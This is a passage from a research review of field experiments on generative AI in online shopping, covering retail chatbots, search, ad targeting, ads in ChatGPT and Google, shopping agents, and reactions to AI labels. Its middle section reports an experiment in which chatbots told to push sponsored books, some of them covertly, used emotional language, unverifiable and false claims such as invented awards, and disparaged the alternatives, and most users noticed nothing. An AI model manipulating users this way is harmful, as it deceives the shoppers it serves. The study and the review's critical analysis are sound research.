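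| Push messages to phones | Standard messages written by staff | +1.6% (could be chance) | +3.0% |
| Titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% (could be chance) | −2.3% (could be chance) |
| Contesting chargebacks | Help from outsourced workers | No data; 15% more success | No data |
| Translating live customer service chats | Filipino agents without AI translation | No data; 5.2% higher satisfaction | No data |

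A chargeback is a card payment that a bank takes back from a seller after the customer disputes it. The researchers had only the company analysts' results for chargebacks and live chats, and the analysts didn't report whether those results could be due to chance.

Three of the five authors had ties to the company. Kaifu Zhang was an employee during the project, and Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan were paid or unpaid consultants; the paper doesn't specify which. The company's managers chose which uses to test, favouring those they thought most promising, so other uses might do less well. The randomisation appears sound, because the groups had similar shopping histories before the experiments.

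### Why the chatbot had the largest effect

The chatbot experiment covered 44,614 people who asked a question before buying one of the retailer's own products. The company reserved its few human agents for problems after a sale, so people in the control group were told only that no one was available. With the chatbot, average spending rose 16.3%, from about $1.69 to $1.96 per person. This increase therefore mostly reflects the effect of getting help compared with getting none.

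People who got no answer may also have left in annoyance, which would make the chatbot look better. To check this, the researchers compared it with human agents. Sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot, but the margin of error runs from about 6% lower to 14% higher, so the chatbot may have done as well as the agents, or moderately better or worse. Together, the two comparisons imply that human agents alone would have raised sales by about 12% over no help, and that most of the chatbot's 16.3% gain therefore came from answering people at all.

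Sales were highest when the chatbot answered first and passed unresolved questions to a person. They were 25% higher than with no help and 11.5% higher than with human agents alone. The evidence for the 11.5% difference is weaker because it meets only a looser standard of statistical significance than researchers normally use.

### Smaller gains in search and on product pages

Shoppers in the control groups for search and product pages already had a working service, which left less for AI to improve. The retailer stores its product information in English, so it has to translate queries in other languages. The old system translated the words, while the new one was also designed to infer what the shopper wanted. The retailer tested the new system in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which its search had served poorly. Clicks rose by 1.1%, and there were signs that buyers viewed slightly fewer products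 before buying. The gain could well be smaller in Spanish or French, where the old translations were probably better.

The company had AI write descriptions for about 45,000 of its own products and placed them above any existing text. Many of these products came from Chinese suppliers who present goods mainly through pictures, and nearly half had little or no written description. In the English-language part of the test, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words, while the change for products with longer descriptions was almost exactly zero. This is a reason not to expect the same gain at a store that already has good descriptions.

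Results for AI summaries of customer reviews fit this pattern. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes a three-week test on 493,208 products at a large online store in March 2025. The new page showed a summary above the reviews and had buttons for filtering them by subject, such as comfort or size. The conversion rate rose by 0.5%, which was again significant by the looser statistical standard. Shoppers without the summary could still read the reviews, so a small effect is plausible.

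### Push messages and advertising titles

Fang and colleagues count push messages among four uses that raised sales, but their table shows that the 1.6% increase could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from about 5% lower sales to 8% higher. There is better evidence that more people bought something, as the conversion rate rose by 3.0%. Only about one person in 600 made a purchase on the day the researchers analysed, so this is roughly 48 extra buyers per million people. With so few buyers, a handful of large orders can hide a small change in total sales.

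The test may also understate the effect, because the company was cautious and sent AI messages to only about 40% of the group assigned to them. If it chose those people at random, the estimated effect on recipients is about 4%, though the uncertainty grows in the same proportion. AI wrote almost 2.7 million different messages, while staff wrote about 2,000.

Advertisements with AI-written titles had 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks, drops that chance can't easily explain, though the change in sales could be chance. The company had not trained the model on shopping advertisements. In one title, for cycling sunglasses, the model removed the words "New Arrival" from the start, where shoppers are most likely to see them. The researchers suggest that Google's system may also have given the new titles a lower quality score, but they couldn't test this. AdLlama, which Meta trained on the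 results of past advertisements, did raise clicks.

### More buyers rather than bigger baskets

In the chatbot test, the rise in sales per person from $1.69 to $1.96 reported above came entirely from more people buying. Sales per person equal the share of people who buy multiplied by the average amount each buyer spends. The share who bought rose from 6.04% to 7.35%, while the average spent per buyer went from about $27.96 to $26.70, a change that could be due to chance.

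It is less certain that the sales gain from the new search came only from more shoppers buying. The conversion rate rose by 1.2%, and spending per buyer rose by an estimated 1.5%. The increase in spending could be chance, but if it is real, it accounts for about half of the gain. Among people who had bought little in the previous month, spending per buyer clearly rose, by 5.1% with the new search and 4.1% with the new descriptions. The researchers' conclusion that baskets stayed the same size therefore holds for buyers on average but not for this group.

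These lighter buyers also accounted for most of the extra sales.

| Change in sales | Bought less than the median in the previous month | Bought more than the median |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | +27.8% | +6.8% |
| Search | +7.5% | −0.6% |
| Product descriptions | +5.6% | 0.0% |
| Push messages | +20.6% | −5.9% |

No change among heavier buyers is distinguishable from zero. People who had logged in less often also responded more to the new search and descriptions. Sales to newer customers rose more than sales to long-standing ones in all four tests, but those differences could be due to chance. According to Fang and colleagues, inexperienced shoppers may find it harder to search well and rely more on the store for information. They may be easier to persuade, which would also explain the results.

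The shoppers who choose to use an AI assistant may differ from those who respond most to AI. Yan, Zhong and colleagues studied 31 million users of Ctrip, a Chinese travel platform, and found that older people, women and customers who were already highly engaged were the most likely to adopt its AI assistant. AI that works in the background, as in search, reaches all shoppers whether or not they choose to use it.

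An article from Columbia Business School, where two of the paper's authors work, reports that smaller and newer sellers gained more than established ones, but in the June 2026 version of the paper, most of those differences could be due to chance.

### How the researchers reach $5 per shopper

The researchers estimated the tools' annual value by multiplying the extra sales per person by the number of test periods that fit in a year. For the search tests, which lasted nine days, they multiplied by about 40.6 (365 / 9).

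| Use of AI | Extra sales per person in the test | Multiplier | Extra sales per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $0.274 | 6 | $1.64 |
| Search | $0.0648 | 40.6 | $2.63 |
| Product descriptions | $0.0104 | 52.1 | $0.54 |
| Push messages | $0.001005 | 365 | $0.37 |
| **Total** | | | **$5.18** |

A more cautious estimate is $4.63, which uses the gain from adding the chatbot to human agents ($0.218) and the unadjusted figure for push messages ($0.000402).

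Both totals rest on generous assumptions. The calculation assumes that a typical shopper asks a question before buying six times a year, although the chatbot test included only people who had asked a question. Half of the total comes from search, and that figure is based on three poorly served languages. The margin of error for search alone runs from about $0.13 to $5.13 a year. The researchers also left out the advertising titles because, they argued, the company could easily improve them, and they assumed that the effects neither fade nor overlap.

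The $5 is revenue, so the retailer still has to pay for the goods and for running the AI. It is also money that shoppers spend, and does not by itself measure what they gain.

### Were shoppers better off?

Dante Donati, a co-author, said in a statement from Columbia Business School that for consumers, "AI makes the process clearer, simpler, and more trustworthy." The main evidence for a benefit to shoppers comes from after the purchase. The researchers tracked returns for a year and compared the share of four- and five-star ratings.

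Returns fell by 3.9% with the new product descriptions and by 11.4% with the push messages. Any change in returns with the chatbot or search could be due to chance. Ratings improved by 4.5% with the chatbot, though this was significant only by the looser statistical standard. They did not clearly change with the other tools. If AI had often led people to buy things they didn't want, returns should have risen, so these results are evidence against that concern.

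These results can't show much more than that. The average buyer in the product description test spent less than $12, and many people won't send a cheap item back across a border even if it disappoints them. Only about one buyer in six left a rating in the search test. The margin of error for chatbot returns includes an increase of more than 10%. The 11.4% fall for push messages is surprisingly large, given that most people in that group received ordinary messages. Because AI changed who bought, the buyers in the two groups may have differed from the start, which weakens the comparison even though people were randomly assigned.

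An experiment run in February 2021 also found higher sales and fewer returns. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, studied 132,199 people on an Asian platform where presenters sell products by live video. Half could use an assistant that answered questions privately during the broadcast. They placed 3.0% more orders than the other half, and their return rate was 12.55% lower. Such broadcasts encourage hasty purchases, so factual answers may have been especially useful. The test predates ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence about today's assistants, and one author worked at Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer.

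A higher conversion rate can come from information or from persuasion. A better search result mainly helps people find what they were looking for, but a chatbot or a product description can also make an ordinary product sound more attractive. Fang and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. The company also withheld the chatbot's conversations for privacy reasons, so the researchers couldn't check whether its answers were true.

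An experiment on a car-selling site in Asia comes closer to separating them, because it varied how much shoppers learned. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, randomly assigned 152,634 users to see different summaries of customer reviews, or none, between November 2024 and August 2025. Some summaries listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, and others only its strengths. The cars cost about $62,000 on average. The results below are for summaries with no label saying who or what wrote them.

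| Share of cars viewed | No summary | Strengths and weaknesses | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper asked for a dealer appointment | 2.49% | 2.51% | 2.70% |
| Shopper bought the car | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The balanced summary barely changed appointments or purchases. Leaving out the weaknesses produced more appointments, so a store that judged its summaries by appointments would choose the version that gave shoppers less information. The differences in purchases could easily be due to chance, since they are based on 60, 70 and 85 sales. Choi and colleagues did not measure whether buyers were happy with their cars.

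The seven experiments held prices fixed to isolate the effect of AI, so they don't show how stores might change prices in response. Suppose better search helps someone find a $20 lamp that is worth $3 more to them than the one they would otherwise have bought. If the price stays at $20, the shopper keeps that benefit, but if the store notices the extra demand and charges $23, the store takes it. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) examines price changes in a theoretical model. Shoppers as a group can lose even when an assistant ranks products accurately and an established seller lowers its price, because the assistant also changes what they buy, and some of those purchases suit them less well. Real stores can also vary the price for each person. Alibaba uses generative AI to tailor coupons to shoppers' behaviour, for instance by sending a discount to someone who lingers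 on a product, according to Jiemian's *AI dominates China's "Double 11" festival*. Its conversion rate rose by 15% in trials. Shoppers who decide quickly may pay more for the same product than those who get the coupon.

The experiments also lasted two months at most, so they can't show whether shoppers kept using the tools once the novelty wore off, or came back to the store more often. Shoppers might have made some of the extra purchases a few weeks later anyway. Others may have replaced purchases from rival stores, whose sales the researchers couldn't see. The researchers looked for losses elsewhere on the same platform and found no statistically significant ones, but the company considered those figures too sensitive to publish. If a shopper buys a phone charger from the retailer instead of from a competitor at the same price, the retailer gains a sale, but the shopper saves a little time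 at most.

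## Can personalised messages and chatbots steer what people buy?

A store's chatbot can raise sales by answering questions, but a company can also instruct it to push particular products. In an experiment with 2,012 people in early 2026, 61% chose a sponsored product when a chatbot argued for it, compared with 22% when a search page listed it first. Few of them noticed that they were being steered. Messages tailored to someone's personality or data have a weaker record, with gains in some studies and none in others. ChatGPT and Google's AI search already show advertisements with their answers, and OpenAI promises that the advertisements don't affect what ChatGPT recommends.

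### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can weigh, as when an advert tells a swimmer that a shampoo removes chlorine. Philosophers often define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. For example, a countdown clock that restarts whenever the page reloads exploits the fear of missing out and gives the shopper no true information about the shampoo. On this view, manipulation can wrong people even when they like what they end up with, because it bypassed their judgement.

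One objection to this account is that a manipulator can leave people's reasoning intact. Suppose a chatbot earns its owner a commission on one of five shampoos. It lists the real strengths of that one and the real weaknesses of the other four. Every statement is true and the shopper draws a sensible conclusion, yet many people would call this manipulative. Defenders of the account can reply that the chatbot exploits the shopper's reasonable assumption that it judged all five by the same standard. If that is right, no single sentence in the chat reveals the manipulation, and someone has to compare how the chatbot described the promoted shampoo with how it described the others.

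### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had American e-book readers choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. No publisher had paid for this, and because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the others. If promotion had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

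One group used an ordinary search page with ten results at a time, the two sponsored ones at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot. For each request, it found five matching books, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a row that people could swipe through. The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The tests took place in January and February 2026.

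| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
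| Chatbot told to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference in itself, and the increase from 22.4% to 26.8% could be due to chance. The large effect came from instructing the models to persuade. Without that instruction, they described sponsored and ordinary books in almost the same way. No model differed significantly from the others, but each had only about 80 people per condition, so the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points between two models.

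The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people scored zero, because only 22.3% of those with the persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those with the secretly persuasive one noticed any bias. People who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. In the first group, 80% of the books they named were sponsored, compared with 68% in the second.

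The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Going by the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The labels may have helped a little, but even a 12-point fall would cancel only about a third of the chatbot's 39-point advantage over the search page. This comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the researchers tested labels and secrecy in a second study, two weeks after the first, with new participants.

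The labelled group's detection score of 35.1% may understate how well some people understood the situation. The survey asked whether they had perceived bias or steering, and a person who sees an honest label may well answer no. Salvi and colleagues instead suggest that people noticed the label but didn't take it into account when they judged the chatbot's advice.

### How the chatbots persuaded people

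Two of the researchers read samples of the chats and listed 11 strategies, six that make a book more attractive and five that make it less so. The researchers then used three newer models to search all 1,207 persuasive chats for these strategies, counting a strategy only when all three models found it. The results agreed closely with human judgements on a sample. The table covers the most important strategies in the group whose chatbot was told to persuade, without labels or secrecy.

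| What the chatbot did | Sponsored books compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Used superlatives or emotional language | 96 points more often |
| Linked the book to the person's own tastes | 65 points more often |
| Made plausible claims that the catalogue couldn't confirm | 43 points more often |
| Used the book's popularity as a selling point | 33 points more often |
| Made false claims, such as an invented award | 3 points more often |
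| Added caveats or warnings | 55 points less often |
| Gave only a flat, minimal description | 42 points less often |

The other four strategies were unfavourable comparisons with another book, unverifiable claims that readers had disliked a book, plainly false criticism, and presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. Some chatbots in the labelled group used the last strategy, turning the warning into a selling point.

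Criticising the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. In chats where the chatbot warned about all the ordinary books but not the sponsored one, people were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book than in chats where it treated the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for linking a book to the person's tastes. Praise had no measurable link with people's choices, but almost every chat contained it, so there was little to compare it with. These figures are only associations, because the models chose their strategies in response to each person, and easily convinced people may have prompted them to use more of these strategies.

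This helps explain why labels had so little effect. A "Sponsored" label shows which book someone is promoting, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has also talked down the other four. The chatbots used nearly the same strategies with labels as without them.

Chatbots that had to hide their aim toned these methods down. They linked sponsored books to people's tastes 33 percentage points more often than other books, compared with 65 points for chatbots that did not have to hide it, and they almost stopped giving the other books flat descriptions. Holding back to stay unnoticed made them less persuasive, and differences in strategy and wording accounted for over 90% of the gap. Even so, 40.7% of people who used the secretive chatbots chose a sponsored book, roughly twice the rate expected by chance.

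### Did people want what they chose?

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. In each of the five groups, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots really convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure should have taken the cash more often.

The test is less reassuring than that. About two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book that would cost around $7, so most of them cared little about their choice, whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them to make it. The five books in each set also matched the same request, and steering someone from one suitable thriller to another does them little harm. If the books were close substitutes, the groups would be expected to have similar results. People rated the chatbots more highly than the search page,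 but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points from roughly 35%, or about one in seven of those who had kept it. But people with ordinary books had little reason to change their minds. If everyone who changed had a sponsored book, and people had kept sponsored and ordinary books at the same rate, then nearly a quarter of those who had kept a sponsored book after ordinary persuasion gave it up. Most still kept it. This weakens the claim that the chatbots harmed them, but it doesn't settle whether they were manipulated, because someone can be content with a book and still object that the adviser was working for somebody else.

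Nobody in the experiment was spending their own money. People would probably check more carefully when choosing a laptop or a loan, and a bad choice would cost them far more. A single session also can't show whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps promoting things or come to rely on it. However, the sponsored books were chosen at random. A real advertiser could promote products only to the people they suit, which might make the persuasion both stronger and less harmful. Or it could pay most to promote the products with the highest profit margins, which would be worse for shoppers.

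Real conversations with AI assistants rarely show what people went on to buy. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 67 shopping conversations from 2023 to 2025, most of them about hotels and travel. The assistant offered options or named places to buy in 52 of them. Only 18 contained a later message about the same purchase, and nobody reported buying something or giving up. Tannenbaum's company helps brands become more visible in AI answers, but this result doesn't strengthen the case for its services.

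Tannenbaum also cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults. Among those who used AI at least occasionally, 57.5% had at some point bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share had decided against a purchase because of one. These figures count anyone who was influenced at least once, so a small effect per conversation is enough to produce them. For example, if someone has 20 shopping conversations and each has a 4% chance of leading to a purchase, the chance of at least one purchase is 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%.

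### Do tailored messages work better?

Companies also use generative AI to write a different message for each customer. The largest gain comes from a field experiment in *Frontiers* by Kapoor and Kumar (2025), who worked with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products. They randomly divided 21,328 existing customers into three groups and sent them advertisements over WhatsApp.

The first group received a video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador greeted each customer by name and talked about products related to their purchases. The AI system made the copy from 10 to 15 minutes of real footage and matched the speech and facial movements to each script. The company's marketing team kept control of the wording. The second group received personalised images with text, and the third received a video that was the same for everyone.

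*Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports that the personalised videos had a click-through rate 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalised images and 6.5 points higher than the generic video. A later article from the same institute, Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal*, gives the gains as 9.4% and 6.5%, which makes them look much smaller. If the generic video had a click-through rate of 10%, a gain of 6.5 percentage points would bring the rate to 16.5%, but a gain of 6.5% would bring it to only 10.65%.

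Only the 6.5-point gain measures the effect of personalisation, because the images in the other comparison were personalised too. Together, the two figures imply that the generic video, which used no personal data, beat the personalised images by about 3 points. Each customer saw just one advertisement. Hearing a familiar face say your name is surprising the first time, but the effect may fade once every shop does it. The researchers measured clicks, which may not have led to sales.

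AI makes personalised videos much cheaper to produce, which may be a stronger reason for companies to use them. The researchers estimate that 100,000 videos would cost $220,000 with AI, including $120,000 to hire a celebrity and make the digital copy, compared with $12 million to record each one individually. But no company would record that many, so the realistic alternative is a generic video, and a company has to decide whether the extra clicks are worth the extra expense.

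Evidence on messages tailored to personality is mixed. *LLM-Generated Ads* tested advertisements aimed at people who scored high on openness (an interest in new experiences) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The 400 participants chose the AI's tailored advertisements 51.1% of the time and those by human experts 48.9% of the time, a difference that could be chance. This shows that AI can tailor advertisements about as well as people can, but not that tailoring works. In a second study, the advertisements used general appeals instead of tailoring to personality, and the 800 participants chose the AI versions 59.1% of the time. The AI versions did best when they appealed to authority or to what other people do.

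Earlier research is mixed on whether personalising messages makes them more persuasive. *LLM-Generated Ads* cites four studies by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT's messages worked better when they matched the reader's psychological profile. It also cites Argyle and colleagues, who found only modest gains over a well-written generic message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which microtargeting, or using data to tailor messages to individuals or small groups, added little to a strong generic prompt. Several of these studies dealt with politics, where people may hold firmer views than they do about consumer products.

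An experiment on charity appeals suggests one reason for the disagreement. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals brought in more donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Tailoring can therefore backfire if the information behind it is wrong. If a correct guess about a customer gained 3 extra sales per thousand messages and a wrong guess lost 2, a company would have to guess right more than 40% of the time to increase its sales. Digital twins built from more than 500 of a person's answers were still poor at predicting that person's other answers, so guesses based on a few purchases or clicks will often be wrong.

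A chatbot has less need to guess what shoppers want, because they have just told it. In the book experiment, linking a book to a person's stated tastes was the only form of praise clearly associated with that person choosing it. If this holds more widely, what people type into a chat will be worth more to advertisers than a personality profile.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The test covered adults in the United States on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan. By 21 October, advertising was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. People on more expensive plans see no advertisements. Free users can also remove them, but then they get fewer messages and lose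 features such as image generation.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that a system separate from the chat model chooses the labelled advertisement that appears below an answer. The choice depends on the topic and purpose of the conversation, advertisers' bids and each advertisement's likely relevance. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the system uses a language model to interpret what the user wants over several messages. The chat model has no access to the advertisement unless the user shares it. OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the answers.

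Google shows advertisements in AI Mode, the version of its search engine that answers in conversation. In October 2026 it announced that they would reach ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and would also appear after follow-up questions in the United States. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google promises to label them clearly. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a conversation in which rows of sponsored phones and phone cases followed two of the answers. Advertisers in the United States can't opt out of these positions, and Google doesn't tell them which question triggered an advertisement.

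Google's separate Gemini app may be the next to carry advertisements. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said there were no plans for them, but another senior executive later said Google was "not ruling them out", according to Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that by 7 December Google was preparing to introduce advertisements and to use people's conversations to detect when they might want to buy something.

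ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A headline published alongside Adegbola's article on 7 December put it at $3 billion.

### Can users rely on the promise of independent answers?

If ChatGPT works as OpenAI describes, its advertising is milder than that of any chatbot in the book experiment, where the recommendations always included the sponsored book. The closest match is the neutral chatbot that listed the sponsored book first, and its effect could have been due to chance. The 61% figure therefore gives an idea of how much a company could gain by including sponsored products in a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't estimate ChatGPT's current effect on shoppers.

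Users would be unlikely to catch a company that did so. When the chatbot hid its aim, about 85% of people noticed no bias. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that advertising had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but people can't react to steering they don't notice, so those measures would change only after someone exposed it. *LLM-Generated Ads* cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which people often overlooked personalised advertisements embedded in a chatbot's answers, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them. A company that depends on trust has good reason to keep its promise, though a shortage of money would also give it good reason to break the promise quietly.

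Company policy can also change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort", as Salvi and colleagues note, and Google went from having no plans for advertisements in Gemini to preparing them within a year. OpenAI's promise is more specific than those earlier remarks, so it is easier to hold the company to it. Outside auditors could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising and count how often it recommends the brand. They would need to repeat the questions many times because answers vary by chance, and the brand's own publicity could also affect the answers. If auditors had access to the model's instructions, they could check directly for a hidden preference.

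Salvi and colleagues call for such audits, for separating recommendations from commercial aims, and for limits on the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use. Their results best support separation, because the chatbots treated all the books alike until someone told them to sell. The case for labels alone is weaker, although advertising laws rely heavily on labels.

### Privacy

A shopper who wants good advice from a chatbot has to tell it something about herself, such as a scalp condition, a tight budget or a new baby. The company can use the same details to choose advertisements for her. The privacy objection is that she shared them to get advice, and the company uses them to sell her things. Defenders can reply that an advertisement based on the conversation is more useful to her than a random one, and that it pays for a service she gets free.

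OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and not people's chats, names or email addresses. It also keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and shows none to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies these accounts using the age people state and a prediction based on signs such as the topics they discuss and when they use ChatGPT, which involves some profiling of adults too.

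When personalisation is on, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to advertisements. Users can switch it off and delete their advertising data, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days. Personalised advertisements were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Even with personalisation off, the system can still use the current conversation, general location and type of device, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. People who want no advertisements based on what they write have to pay, accept the tighter limits or use a temporary chat.

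Advertisers can also infer what someone discussed without seeing the chat. They can tell OpenAI what sort of conversation an advertisement suits. If a shampoo company chooses conversations about hair loss and someone clicks through to its website, the company can guess what that person was discussing. If she then enters her name to place an order, the company can link that guess to her name. OpenAI says it has safeguards against targeting very narrow groups, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

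Tailored messages outside chatbots raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. The Indian retailer used its own purchase records, which customers would expect it to have, but a video that greets customers by name and suggests products based on past purchases can also show them how closely the shop tracks what they buy. Almost half of customers find personalised messages irrelevant or intrusive, according to Gartner figures that Zaino cites. A company can avoid some of the intrusion by using only what customers would expect it to know. It may lose little by doing so, because the gains from finer targeting are often small.

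### When an AI agent does the buying

Some assistants can now act as agents, carrying out tasks instead of only giving advice. On certain phones in the UK, India and Japan, Google's Gemini can operate food-delivery and taxi apps, but the user confirms the final order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). In May 2026 Google introduced Gemini Spark, an agent that keeps working on a task over time, and announced plans for an AI-powered shopping cart called Universal Cart (Fortune, 2026). Agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can make purchases themselves.

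AI shopping agents could protect people from much of today's marketing. An agent can read the terms of 50 phone contracts, and a countdown clock gives it no reason to rush. Sellers will try to influence agents too, for instance by writing product pages to suit AI, but a well-designed agent could check their claims against reviews and test results more thoroughly than most people would.

Shopping agents are risky when the shopper no longer sees the alternatives. In the book experiment, people saw all five books, and 39% of those with a persuasive chatbot still chose one it wasn't promoting. An agent that buys a book on its own removes that last chance to choose another. Asking the user to confirm the order only partly restores it, because the confirmation screen shows only the agent's choice. People may also stop reading these screens after approving a few dozen sensible orders.

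Agents also make it harder to keep advertising separate from advice. An advertisement below an answer is worth little if nobody reads the answer, so companies that offer free agents may look for other income, such as commissions from sellers. A commission rewards the company for the choice of product, and the book experiment found the largest effect at the point of choice. On its pages about ChatGPT advertising, OpenAI promises independent answers but doesn't mention purchases by agents. An equivalent promise for agents would have to cover which products an agent considers, how it ranks them and whether anyone pays when it buys.

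An agent could help by listing the two or three best options it rejected, with their prices, and disclosing any payment its owner receives from the sale. Experience with labels suggests that many people would ignore the payment notice. Listing the rejected options might help more, since a shopper who sees the same shampoo at a lower price doesn't need to work out whether the agent was biased.

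## How do people react when they learn that AI was used?

People tend to rate an advertisement lower once they know that AI made it. In one Google campaign, labelled AI advertisements got 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human-made ones. The penalty varies with the product, the wording of the disclosure and the amount of human work people think went into the advertisement. A 2026 test of labelled video commercials found no measurable harm. Most people say they want companies to disclose their use of AI, but a company that does so may lose sales to one that doesn't.

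### Beauty advertisements made in three ways

Hyesoo Lee and Anindya Ghose of New York University and Vilma Todri and Panagiotis Adamopoulos of Emory University compared three kinds of advertisements for beauty products: those made by human experts, experts' advertisements modified by an image model (for example, by changing the background or a face), and those the model created from scratch. The abstract, reprinted in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), describes a laboratory experiment and a field study. The field study ran on the Google Display Network, which places banners on millions of websites and apps, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

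The click-through rates come from Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by a company that sells AI advertising tools.

| Advertisement | Label | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | None | 3.73% |
| AI-created | None | 4.44% |
| AI-created or AI-modified | Disclosed AI | 2.56% (estimate) |

Without a label, AI-created advertisements got 19% more clicks than human-made ones. Advertisements that AI had modified did not do significantly better than the originals, and people in the laboratory found them less realistic, which made those people less inclined to buy. The researchers' explanation is that a model can choose the composition, colours and perspective together when it creates a picture, but has to work around the existing design when it edits one. People also found the AI-created advertisements easier to take in and more emotionally engaging. *The Impact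 of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, found the same difference between creating and modifying.

Clicks rose by roughly another 15% when AI also redesigned the packaging. A company could use such advertisements to choose between packaging designs, but it would then have to make the new bottle so that shoppers could buy the product they clicked on.

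The 19% gain may depend on the human design used for comparison. An illustration in The Decoder shows one human-made shampoo advertisement, five modified versions and four AI-created ones, which matches the campaign's ten conditions. If the researchers used this set, they compared the AI-created advertisements with only one original human design.

### What the 31.5% compares

The 31.5% fall is from 3.73 for human-made advertisements without a label to 2.56 for AI advertisements with one, allowing for rounding. It therefore combines the effect of the label with the effect of using AI. NYU Stern does not state the comparison group, so readers could easily mistake the figure for the effect of labelling an AI advertisement.

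Unlabelled AI-created advertisements had a rate of 4.44%, and the labelled group's rate of 2.56% is 42% lower. But the labelled group also included modified advertisements, which did about as well as human-made ones when they had no label, so the label itself probably reduced the rate by somewhere between 31% and 42%.

The campaign had 105,999 impressions and 4,026 clicks, an average of about 400 clicks for each of the ten conditions. A count of 400 could easily vary by 10% by chance, so chance can't readily explain a fall of nearly a third ("up to 31.5%" in the abstract), but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. As in the Taboola study, the versions may also have reached somewhat different people.

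Some of the lost clicks could come from the extra text itself, whatever it says. In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) used biometric sensors and found that people noticed the labels early and paid less attention to the advertisement's message. The laboratory results suggest that distraction isn't the whole explanation, because people rated identical images lower when they knew that AI had made them.

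### Why people mark AI advertisements down

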